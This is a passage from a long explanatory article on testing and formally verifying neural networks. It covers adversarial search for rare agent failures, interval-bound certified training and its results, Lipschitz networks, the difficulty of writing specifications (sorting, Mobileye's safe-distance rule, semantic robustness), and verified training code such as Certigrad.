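Better estimates also help a developer choose between agents. The team saved 50 versions of the humanoid agent at regular points in its training and tried to pick the most reliable. The median choice fell once in 30,000 episodes with random testing and once in 100,000 with the predictor. The last version fell once in 50,000, so choosing it without any testing would typically have been better than relying on random testing.

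### Failures in simple mazes

The humanoid's falls were rare, but a search for rare failures does not necessarily turn up mostly strange or difficult situations. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues showed this in 2018 in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents that look for a goal in computer-generated three-dimensional mazes, which they see from a first-person view. On average, the agents did as well as people.

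The team let an optimiser change the layout of the maze to lower the agent's expected reward, which was measured by running the agent rather than by using a failure predictor. The optimiser found mazes in which the agents usually failed to reach the goal, although random sampling almost never produced such mazes. According to Kohli and colleagues, the agents still failed in some of these mazes after the team had removed many of the walls, which made the mazes look easier.

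Mazes that caused one agent to fail tended to cause others to fail too, including some with a significantly different network design. This suggests that the failures came from something the agents shared, such as a gap in the range of mazes they trained on. The overlap also means that a developer can use hard mazes found with one agent to test the next.

Nobody had tampered with what these agents saw, and the humanoid agents also fell from poses that their normal environment could produce. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli said that "Nature will find your bug or the adversary will find your bug", warning developers not to assume that a defect they know about will go unfound.

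### When a search finds nothing

After 300,000 random episodes without a failure, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails less than once in 100,000 episodes. The developer doesn't need to know how the agent works, but the result holds only if the agent meets the same mix of situations in use as in the test. It gives little assurance against an attacker, who can deliberately choose a single situation in which the agent fails.

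A directed search that finds no failures does not by itself support such a figure. Its value as evidence depends on whether it would have found a failure if there had been one, and Uesato and colleagues recommend asking this about any evaluation. They could partly answer the question for adversarial training. The classifier's accuracy was 47 per cent under the ordinary attack and 51 per cent under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where the ordinary attack had failed on only 0.2 per cent of images. Because the two attacks search in different ways, their agreement makes it less likely that both missed many errors, but the team called this evidence "far from conclusive".

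A search's record on similar systems also helps. Using the failure predictor, the team found a failure in each of the ten agents they tried it on, always within 56 episodes. If the same search ran for 1,000 episodes on another humanoid agent trained in the same way and found no falls, that agent would probably be more reliable than the others. But it could also have a new kind of weakness that was absent from the predictor's training data.

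## Can a network be trained so that it can be verified?

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how easily a verifier can bound them. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and two nodes, *u* and *v*, both compute ReLU(*x* + 1), so each lies between 0 and 2. A network that outputs 3*u* − 2*v* always gives *x* + 1, which lies between 0 and 2. Interval bounds treat *u* and *v* as independent, so they put the output anywhere between −4 and 6. A network that outputs *u* alone gives the same results, and its interval bounds are exact. Ordinary training depends only on the outputs, so it does not favour either network.

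Verified training makes the verifier's bounds part of what the training procedure minimises. This moves the weights towards values that keep the bounds narrow, so even a crude verifier may be able to prove something about the finished network. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind did this with interval bound propagation (IBP).

### The loss and the schedule

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the right label scores poorly against the others. Gowal and colleagues calculate the loss twice for each image, once from the actual scores and once from worst-case scores, which combine the lower limit for the right label with the upper limit for every other label. If the right label scores highest in the worst case, no permitted change to the image can alter the network's choice of label.

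For example, suppose the right label scores 2.5 on the original image and its only rival scores 1.1. For a small perturbation radius ε, the right label's score lies between 2.0 and 3.1 and its rival's between 0.4 and 1.7. The worst-case scores are 2.0 and 1.7, so the image is provably robust. For a larger ε the ranges grow to 1.2 to 3.9 and −0.3 to 2.5. The worst-case scores are now 1.2 and 2.5, and the proof fails. No successful attack need exist, though. The change that lowers the right label's score to 1.2 may not be the one that raises its rival's to 2.5, and the network may never output either value. (Merging the last layer with the requirement removes some of this slack.)

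The loss for two labels is

ln(1 + e^(rival's score − right label's score)).

This is 0.22 for the actual scores, 0.55 for the worst-case scores at the smaller ε and 1.54 at the larger one. The training procedure minimises a weighted sum:

κ × (loss on actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on worst-case scores).

When κ is 1/2, the total is 0.39 for the smaller ε and 0.88 for the larger. Training can lower the total by increasing the correct label's lead or narrowing the ranges.

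In an untrained network the ranges are usually so wide that the worst-case term gives little guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε at 0, where the worst-case scores equal the actual ones, and raise it slowly while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2 or 0. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained normally for 2,000 steps and then raised ε over the next 10,000. When they trained at ε = 0.4 from the start, no network got more than 11.35 per cent of the digits right, the same score as labelling every digit a 1.

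Other groups had already put bounds into training, but used tighter ones. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang used a semidefinite relaxation, a more demanding kind of convex problem. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used duality, but fixed the multipliers by a formula instead of searching for the best ones. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev passed shapes such as zonotopes through the network during training. Gowal and colleagues found that loose bounds did better on most tests, partly because they are quick to compute, although the earlier work had suggested that good results needed tight ones. One pass through the training data for a small digit classifier took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. The time saved allowed the DeepMind team to train larger networks and try more settings.

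### What the method achieved in 2018

The verified error rate counts every test image that the network gets wrong or for which no proof turns up. For all but the last row below, Gowal and colleagues looked for proofs with an exact solver, allowing it 10 minutes per image before falling back on a relaxation:

| Images and largest change | Earlier verified error | Verified error with IBP | Ordinary error with IBP | Ordinary error, standard training |
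|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 1.06% | 0.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 1.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 29.84% | 16.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 50.51% | 16.66% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | – | 93.87% | 84.04% | 48.84% |

The digits are nearly black and white, so they stay legible after a change of 0.3, which is much larger than the photographs allow. For changes up to that size, the guarantee covered about 92 per cent of the test digits, and the network made only one more mistake per hundred unaltered digits than an ordinary network.

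The photographs were much harder. The CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of 8/255 mislabelled half of the unaltered pictures, three times as many as a network with standard training. On reduced ImageNet, the guarantee covered about 6 per cent of images, compared with 0.1 per cent for a network that gives every image the same one of the 1,000 labels. But the trained network mislabelled 84 per cent of unaltered images, which made it too inaccurate to use as a classifier.

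Comparisons with earlier work also need care. An earlier DeepMind method had already reached an error of 73.33 per cent on CIFAR-10, at a radius slightly below 8/255, so the gain there was smaller than the fall from 78.22 suggests. When Gowal and colleagues retrained the Wong group's method for the digits and checked it with their exact solver, its error at radius 0.1 was 3.01 per cent rather than the published 3.67, so some of that improvement probably came from better checking.

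The increase in network size was clearer. The largest network in the first four rows had 230,000 hidden nodes and 17 million weights, and the ImageNet network had 1.8 million nodes. Reluplex had sometimes needed days to check a single property of a network with 300 nodes. However, the properties were different, and the IBP networks were deliberately trained to have weights that made proof easy.

Training made the crude bounds accurate. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, IBP alone gave a verified error rate of 68.44 per cent, and the exact solver lowered it only to 67.96. Attacks succeeded on 65.23 per cent of the images, so fewer than 3 in 100 remained undecided, and a better verifier could have improved the result only on those.

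### The results of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training. An attack may miss the most harmful change, so the loss it finds is at most the true worst case, whereas the IBP loss is at least that high. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the two losses, and SABR calculates interval bounds only for a small box around an attacked image. Neither method's training loss is guaranteed to be at least the true worst case, so a separate, more powerful verifier has to produce the proofs after training.

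The latest gains came from adding a teacher, a second network trained only with adversarial training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained the internal features of the student, the network to be verified, to resemble the teacher's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, instead trained the student to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched systematically for better settings of existing methods, without a teacher.

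These papers report certified accuracy, which is 100 per cent minus the verified error rate. Their best results for ReLU networks were:

| Images and largest change | Certified accuracy, IBP in 2018 | Best certified accuracy in 2026 | Ordinary accuracy of the 2026 network | Source of the 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95% | 94.00% | 98.52% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02% | 65.08% | 79.21% | Melis and colleagues |
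| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04% | 35.84% | 53.69% | Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 labels), 1/255 | – | 30.67% | 39.75% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 6.13% | 14.12% | 28.62% | De Palma |

Certified accuracy has improved substantially for small input changes but only slightly for large ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it rose by less than 4 points in eight years. Kaulen and colleagues also showed that much of the progress did not require new losses. With well-chosen settings, plain IBP reached 35.35 per cent, half a point below the best result in the table, and on MNIST it produced the best result. One setting that mattered was the gradual shift of κ, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

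The recent figures probably overstate somewhat how well the networks would do on new images. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by checking results on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse. The proofs are still valid for the test images themselves.

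### Why provable networks are less accurate

Making a network robust lowers its accuracy somewhat, but on CIFAR-10 making it provably robust lowers accuracy much more. At 8/255, the teacher that Melis and colleagues used classified 73.55 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 41.99 per cent under a strong set of attacks. The student scored 53.69 and 36.69 per cent, so it was about 20 points less accurate on unaltered images and no harder to attack. However, the verifier proved the student robust on 35.84 per cent of all test images, while it could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first 10 images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each.

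One explanation is that narrow intervals leave the network with too few useful weights. Gowal and colleagues found that the filters in the first layer of their networks, which pick out simple visual patterns, were mostly close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity. Making the network larger helps, but it also makes the intervals grow faster in early training. Results with the newer losses support this explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the IBP term between 0.05 and 0.0005. As they lowered it, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain weight the network became too hard to verify and certified accuracy fell sharply.

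Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results, even though tighter bounds should rule out fewer good networks. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of the loosest bounds. Under a tighter relaxation, a small change to the weights can make the loss jump, which makes the loss a poor guide for adjusting them further. If this is right, part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the search, and there may be networks that are both accurate and provable that nobody has found a way to train.

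De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at larger radii. He cites SortNet, a network with a different design, which reached 40.39 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above any ReLU network. But SortNet does worse than the best ReLU networks at 2/255 (56.94 per cent) and on Tiny ImageNet (18.18 per cent), so its lead on one test is weak evidence of a general limit.

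SortNet belongs to a family of networks that come with a guarantee built in. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the principle. A network's Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the right label's score can fall by at most *L*ε and a rival's can rise by at most *L*ε. The label therefore cannot change as long as

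2*L*ε < the right label's lead.

With *L* = 1 and a lead of 0.08, the guarantee holds for any ε below 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 brightness levels. Finding the lead takes a single run of the network. Every ordinary ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant too, but the easy bound on it, the product of its layers' constants, is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1 and train the network to produce large leads.

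Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and adding more soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet and found that certified accuracy kept improving with size. This suggests that a shortage of capacity explains part of the gap, at least for this design. Their percentages are not comparable with those in the tables because they are based on a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, rather than on the change to each pixel. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 can alter every colour value by about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness level, or take a single value from zero to full brightness.

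## What should be proved?

A proof is worth only as much as the requirement it establishes. Rohin Shah, whose Alignment Newsletter summarised research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, illustrated this with program synthesis, in which a person writes a requirement and a computer finds a program that meets it. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, he wrote, new students often write

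if *i* < *j*, then *A*[*i*] < *A*[*j*],

where *A*[*i*] is the number in position *i* of the output. In other words, every number must be smaller than the numbers after it. The computer may then produce a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the requirement for every input, and a verifier would correctly return yes. Another solution ignores the numbers it receives and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length.

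The missing requirement is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as often as it did before. *Another classic mis-specification*, teaching material from the University of Washington, adds this condition and also allows equal numbers in the output, which the students' requirement had ruled out. Without the second change, no program could sort 3, 1, 3, because every rearrangement contains two equal numbers. The corrected version still allows items that tie to appear in any order, so a clinic that sorts its patients by age would need a further condition if it wanted patients of the same age to stay in order of arrival.

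Programmers still have to guard against writing specifications that a trivial program can satisfy. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025) describes CLEVER, a benchmark on which language models write programs together with proofs. Its designers avoided specifications that "allow vacuous solutions".

Once somebody notices the loophole in the specification for sorting, one more line closes it, but nobody knows what line to add for a network that recognises pedestrians.

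### Specifying the whole machine

The Berkeley group's answer was to leave the pedestrian detector unspecified. As Seshia and colleagues put it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, explain why they expect this to help. When a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is very hard to write, and perhaps impossible. But engineers built the machine around it for a purpose that they can usually state precisely. For an automatic braking system, the survey gives the requirement

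always (the car is moving ⇒ its distance to every obstacle is greater than Δ),

where Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula is in temporal logic, the notation that the group also used to score simulated runs.

A car that never leaves its parking space always meets this requirement. Engineers can rule this out by also requiring the car to reach its destination eventually. A harder problem is that a carefully driven car violates the requirement whenever another driver follows it too closely. To fix this, engineers have to specify which driver is responsible for the gap.

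A requirement on the whole car also does not specify what the network inside it must do. The Berkeley group could identify the situations where the network's errors mattered, but the survey describes the result as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

### Mobileye's safe distance

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published a rule for assigning responsibility, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose proving that a car never causes an accident and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by others. They reject the goal of proving that a car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in by traffic on every side cannot stop the others from hitting it. They present their model as a mathematical reading of the duty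 of care in tort law.

Its best-known rule sets the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. Let the rear car travel at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime. It then brakes at a comfortable rate *b*, while the front car may brake at its emergency rate *B*. The safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*,

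or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. In the worst case:

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 400/16 = 25 metres.
2. The rear car speeds up for one second before it responds. It covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
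3. It then brakes comfortably and needs another 484/8 = 60.5 metres.

The rear car travels 81.5 metres and the front car 25, so the rear car must start at least 56.5 metres, or 2.8 seconds, behind. If the front car brakes less sharply, it travels further and leaves more room, so one short calculation covers every way it might slow down.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) treats such a rule as a condition, here that the gap exceeds *d*, paired with a response that is safe if the condition holds when the response begins. This fits the Simplex architecture, since a learned planner can drive the car until the condition fails, and the verified backup then carries out the response. Changing the planner does not affect the proof. By contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take some 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes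 at most one death in a billion hours, and they say engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

System-level specification has been most successful for driving safety. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the approach as more about breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a program can check than about how to drive safely. It works for driving because engineers can state the requirement in distances, speeds and braking rates, which physics already defines.

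### What the safe distance takes for granted

The safe-distance guarantee assumes, among other things, that the car's measurements are correct. If the front car is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the car behind will keep a gap of 56.5 metres when it needs 67.4. If the sensors miss the front car, the car behind will not apply the rule at all. The proof therefore does not cover perception, the part that nobody knew how to specify.

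Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that engineers can test perception separately, on recorded data, because what a car sees depends much less on other drivers' reactions than its driving decisions do. They also recommend at least two independent systems for detecting any object. If each system misses something dangerous once in 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Checking each system then takes on the order of 100,000 hours of data rather than a billion. But heavy fog can blind a camera and weaken a laser scanner at the same time, and the two failure rates can't be multiplied when the misses share a cause. Even when the misses are independent, the guarantee for the sensors is only statistical, unlike the mathematical proof for the planner.

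The distance the rule requires also depends on the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement. If ice limits the rear car to braking at 1 metre per second squared while the front car is on a dry stretch, the formula gives 238 metres instead of 56.5. A car that always kept the larger distance would be safe, but few people would want to ride in it. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets and proving safety within each. The car then has to recognise which set it is in. It may also adjust too late when it moves from one set to another, for example by reaching ice with a gap that was legal on the dry road.

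Finally, the rule assumes limits on what other drivers do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it does not travel the 25 metres that the formula allows for. A rear car that kept exactly the required distance and braked no harder than *b* would hit it at about 14 metres per second. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) promises formal guarantees "when all agents comply" with the model. If other drivers do not comply, a car that follows the rule can still crash, and the theorem shows only that it would not be to blame. Blame also depends on the values of ρ, *b* and *B*, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to settle in discussion with regulators. A longer assumed response time makes the car safer but slows traffic, and the right balance cannot be settled by proof.

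### When the network is the whole system

Moving the requirement up to the whole machine helps only if there is a machine around the network. The Berkeley survey contrasts networks that serve as a car's eyes with a network that decides who gets a loan. In that case the network is the entire system, so its designers have to specify the decisions themselves. The survey collects the kinds of property that researchers had tried to state:

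| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | The whole machine meets a condition | A moving car keeps its distance |
| Robustness | A small change to the input does not change the output | A slightly noisy photograph keeps its label |
| Input-output relation | If the input meets one condition, the output meets another | A network that sorts lists returns them in order |
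| Semantic invariance | Inputs that are equivalent for the task get the same answer | A car detector still finds a car that has moved within the picture |
| Monotonicity | Raising a certain input never lowers the output | A higher income, all else equal, never costs anyone a loan |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | Every group has the same approval rate |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs in use resemble those in training | Street scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes |
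| Coverage | A set of tests exercises enough of the network | The tests activate certain nodes |
| Temporal | A sequence of outputs meets a condition | A network with memory never enters a forbidden state |
| Learning algorithm | The training software does what its mathematics prescribes | A proof assistant finds errors in the training code |

The survey also separates properties that a single run can violate from hyperproperties, whose violations show up only when runs are compared. A single collision shows that a car broke its distance rule. Monotonicity in lending is a hyperproperty, because showing a violation requires both a rejected applicant and one who earned less and was approved. Robustness around one chosen photograph can be disproved with a single altered copy, but robustness for all photographs is a hyperproperty, so Katz and colleagues had to analyse two copies of a network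 side by side.

Most of the loan properties have the same weakness as the students' sorting rule. A network that rejects every applicant is robust and monotone and treats all groups alike, because its answer never changes. These properties rule out particular kinds of bad decision but don't define a good one. In practice, that definition comes from a set of past decisions, which may themselves have been bad.

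### What ε leaves out

Robustness within a perturbation radius became the standard property partly because it is easy to state. It requires only a labelled photograph and a number, ε, for the radius, with no need to define a pedestrian. The verified error rate also counts every misclassified test image as a failure, so a network cannot score well by giving every image the same answer.

But ε limits the change to each pixel separately, and many harmless changes to a scene alter some pixels a lot. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, pixels along its edges can go from 0 to 1. A proof for changes of up to 0.3, the largest radius in common use for digits, does not cover this shift. Dimming a photograph by a tenth lowers its brightest pixels by about 25 of the 255 levels, three times the usual limit of 8 for colour photographs. Rotation, fog, a new camera angle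 or a hat on the pedestrian can also fall outside the region.

A larger ε does not solve the problem. At ε = 0.5, every pixel of any picture may change to mid-grey, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 can both become the same plain grey square. No classifier can label that square correctly both times, so the requirement is impossible to meet.

Madry, whose group had developed the standard form of adversarial training, told an audience at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that the overarching challenge was a "lack of proper specification", and used ε as his example. According to his slides, researchers had made much progress on robustness, but he asked whether this was the right way to approach it.

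The Berkeley survey's proposal was to measure changes in the features of the scene rather than in the pixels, an idea that the group's 2022 article also recommends. If *s* is the list of features and *R* the program that renders it as an image, the network is semantically robust if

*s* ≈ *s*′ ⇒ *f*(*R*(*s*)) ≈ *f*(*R*(*s*′)).

Moving a car 10 centimetres to the left would then be a small change even if it altered thousands of pixels. But somebody has to choose the features and decide which scenes count as similar. The proof also covers only images that *R* can produce, so if the program cannot draw fog, the proof does not cover foggy scenes. The survey called the existing work on such features very preliminary.

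### Energy, sums and meanings

In *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind tried to prove more interesting things about a network's output. They started from the observation that some mistakes matter more than others. A driving system may mistake a dog for a cat, but it must not mistake a tree for a car. They worked with three properties.

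**Energy.** A network predicts the next state of a pendulum that is slowing down through friction. A pendulum of mass *m* and length *l*, at height *h* and turning at speed ω, has the energy

*E* = *mgh* + ½*ml*²ω²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The requirement is that the predicted state never has more energy than the present one. Suppose a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre is at a height of 0.2 metres and turning at 1 radian per second. Its energy is about 2.46 joules. If the network predicts a height of 0.21 metres at the same speed, the energy rises to 2.56 joules, which is physically impossible.

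A network reads handwritten numbers that an accounting program then adds up. The expected error in the sum must be at most 1. When the network reads a 3 and a 5, and gives a 30 per cent probability to the 3 being an 8, the expected error is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the requirement fails. If it gives a 90 per cent probability to the 3 being a 4, the expected error is 0.9, and the requirement holds even though the network has almost certainly misread the digit.

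The semantic distance between two labels is based on WordNet, a database of how English words relate in meaning. The average distance from the true label, weighted by the network's probabilities, must be at most 0.23. The team chose this limit so that the network would be allowed to confuse a truck with a ship but not with a frog.

Existing verifiers could not check these properties because they handled only requirements that are linear in the network's outputs, such as "the right label's score minus its rival's is positive". Energy contains a square and probabilities contain exponentials, so Qin and colleagues relaxed the requirement as well as the network. For instance, if ω lies between 1 and 3, the verifier can replace ω² with the straight line 4ω − 3, which is never below it. At ω = 2 the line gives 5 instead of 4, so the verifier slightly overestimates the energy. As in the team's dual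 method, the verifier proves the property if the largest violation in the relaxed problem is not positive.

To see how much the overestimates mattered, the team also searched for counterexamples. Any input region with neither a proof nor a counterexample remained undecided:

- For semantic distance on CIFAR-10, fewer than 0.9 per cent of the test images were undecided at changes of up to 6/255.
- For sums of two digits, fewer than 1.5 per cent were undecided at up to 2/255, but about 13 per cent at 6/255.
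- The pendulum has only three state variables, so the team could check a fine grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the grid showed no violation around 73.98 per cent of the test states, and the verifier proved the property for 70 per cent. At 0.06 the gap between the two methods was 22 points.

The team penalised the pendulum network in training for predicting a gain in energy, but it still predicted one near roughly a quarter of the test states.

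Qin and colleagues also asked whether the proofs could help choose between networks. For each task, they trained two networks with similar test accuracy but different training penalties. For the pendulum, the verifier proved the energy property around 64.16 per cent of test states for one network and 34.53 per cent for the other. (The radius was again 0.06, where a 22-point gap would leave at most 52 per cent, so the two experiments presumably differed in some detail.) When each network predicted 200 steps in a row, the one with the higher percentage stayed close to the true motion and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. This result is a good reason to check more than accuracy, but it comes from one pair of networks, and the team had trained the better one to respect energy. A simple search for violations might also have distinguished them.

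None of the properties is complete. For example, a network that always predicts a pendulum hanging motionless at its lowest point satisfies the requirement never to add energy, however the pendulum is actually moving. The richer requirements also apply only to the same small regions as before. Qin and colleagues wanted to cover every "reasonable" input, but they could not define what counts as a reasonable picture of a digit, so they used inputs close to the test examples. In the general problem, "if *x* is in *X*, then *f*(*x*) is in *Y*", they improved the choice of *Y* but did not change *X*.

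In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), François Terrier, a programme director at the French research institute CEA List, draws a similar distinction from an industry perspective. He separates learned controllers that replace a mathematically defined function, such as ACAS Xu, from networks that have no formal specification. Engineers can verify the controllers against the function's definition, but they can analyse little beyond robustness in the other networks. Terrier's institute analysed the robustness of a system that monitors anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms, and proved that the system met its specification within a defined operating range.

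Terrier also suggests that a simulator can serve as the specification for a network developed with it. Any mistakes in the simulator would then carry over to the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned that such mistakes are hard to rule out even after careful checks, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving style may be wrong for another. For example, a new planner might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

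### Learning the specification

If nobody can write the requirement down, a program might infer it. The Berkeley agenda recommends specification mining, which derives requirements from a system's recorded behaviour and other material. Suppose a program examines thousands of safe simulated drives and finds that the detector never lost sight of a nearby pedestrian for more than three frames. It could then propose "at most three frames" as a requirement. Seshia and colleagues wanted such "likely" specifications only for testing components, where an approximate one is useful. It is a much weaker basis for a proof, because four frames might also have been safe, or three might be too many at night and the drives might all have taken place by day.

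Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, describe a chicken-and-egg problem. People use machine learning because they cannot define the task precisely, but verification requires a precise definition. In their view, robustness around labelled examples is already a learned specification, but an extremely overfitted one because it covers only the immediate surroundings of each example.

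Their alternative groups inputs by which of the network's ReLU nodes they activate. A node is active if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. Inputs of the same class tend to produce similar activation patterns. In a network with four nodes, the pattern (1, 0, ∗, ∗) covers every input that activates the first node but not the second, regardless of the other two. A verifier then tries to prove that every input with this pattern gets the same label. To make the pattern as general as possible, the simplest version of the method replaces one 1 or 0 at a time with ∗ and keeps the change if the proof still succeeds.

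Geng and colleagues compare robust regions with learned patterns on ACAS Xu, using head-on encounters in which the right advice is "weak left". Robust regions around three examples cover 4.23 per cent of these encounters. A pattern learned from the same three examples covers 10.61 per cent, one learned from the whole set covers 26.36 per cent, and a generalised version covers 32.43 per cent. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate which nodes mattered, but existing verifiers could not prove anything about the resulting patterns.

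In the collision-avoidance example, the original table shows which advice is right, but most tasks have no such reference. For photographs, the pattern used to check the network comes from the network itself. If a network has learned to label any animal on grass a cow, the pattern for "cow" may include sheep in a meadow, and the proof that all such images get the label "cow" will succeed. People still have to check that the learned definition matches what they mean, without a formal definition to compare it with.

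DeepMind's team also listed learning specifications, possibly from human feedback, as a research topic. When a reader asked in 2019 whether anyone had published more than the idea itself, Shah replied that he knew of nothing. A comment on Quinn Dougherty's *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* later proposed the more modest approach of treating the learned specification as good but imperfect and searching for behaviour that violates it. An error in the specification then leads to some wasted tests or a missed bug, but not to a false claim of proof.

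### A task is not a data set

Kohli thought specification was the more critical problem. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Wiblin asked whether useful learning systems could be formally verified, and Kohli answered that "you can only verify what you can specify". He saw no fundamental obstacle to the proofs, since computer scientists had solved hard search problems before.

He too described training data as only a partial specification, and Shah's sorting example shows how little such a specification may guarantee. A program can pass any list of examples by storing the answers, which Shah says program synthesis has to prevent. Adding the students' formal requirement does not rule this out. A program that returns the stored answer for every example and an empty list for any other input satisfies both the examples and the requirement but cannot sort.

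People manage with incomplete descriptions because they share concepts. Kohli imagined describing a car to Wiblin as something that has four wheels and can drive itself. If Wiblin then mistook a child's four-wheeled scooter for a car, Kohli would explain that a car is bigger and that people can sit inside it. The correction works because the listener already knows what "bigger" and "inside" mean. Developers cannot assume that a machine knows this. If they can write a concept as an equation, they can check whether the network is consistent with it, as Qin and colleagues did for energy, but nobody has an equation for a car.

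The problem is harder still for a system that could take on any task, and Kohli saw no obvious language for specifying what such a system should do. The system might have concepts of its own, so people would need either a translator or a way to build it around human concepts. Natural language is a candidate, but he doubted that a machine's fluent use of a word would show that it understood the concept. Wiblin suggested changing the situation and checking whether the machine still applied the concept correctly. Kohli agreed and called this a form of testing.

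## How much safety did the agendas promise?

People who talked about verifying AI could mean any of four claims:

- The training software computes what its mathematics prescribes. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, proved this for a program called Certigrad.
- A trained network obeys an input-output property, for example that small changes to a picture never alter its label. DeepMind's team and the developers of Reluplex worked on such proofs.
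- A whole machine is safe in a modelled environment. This was the Berkeley group's goal.
- An advanced AI keeps to the goals that people intended. None of these groups claimed to have proved this. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, put related properties on a list of things worth proving, and Kohli argued that the underlying problems were much the same as those his team already worked on.

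A proof of one claim does not establish the others. Correct training software, for instance, can still produce a dangerous network.

### Certigrad and the training code

Errors in training software are hard to notice because noisy data, a badly chosen model or rounding can cause the same symptoms. Selsam and colleagues' Certigrad paper gives the example of Theano, a machine learning library that was almost ten years old when a user reported that training kept going wrong on one model. The developers needed several experiments just to agree that the cause was probably a bug, and they had still not found it when the paper came out.

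Selsam and colleagues wrote their program, its specification and the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. They demonstrate the method on the function ln(1 + eˣ), whose slope a training program might need. Suppose a programmer writes the slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). At *x* = 0 this gives 1/2, which is correct, so a test at that point would not reveal the mistake. But when the programmer tries to prove the formula for every *x*, Lean reduces the task to proving

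1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

At *x* = 2 the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.88, so no proof exists. The right side is the formula the programmer should have written.

Certigrad's main theorem is about gradients, which tell a training program how the loss would change if it adjusted each weight slightly. Certigrad trains models that make random choices, so it has to estimate the gradient from samples. The theorem is that these estimates are unbiased:

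average of the estimated gradients = gradient of the average loss.

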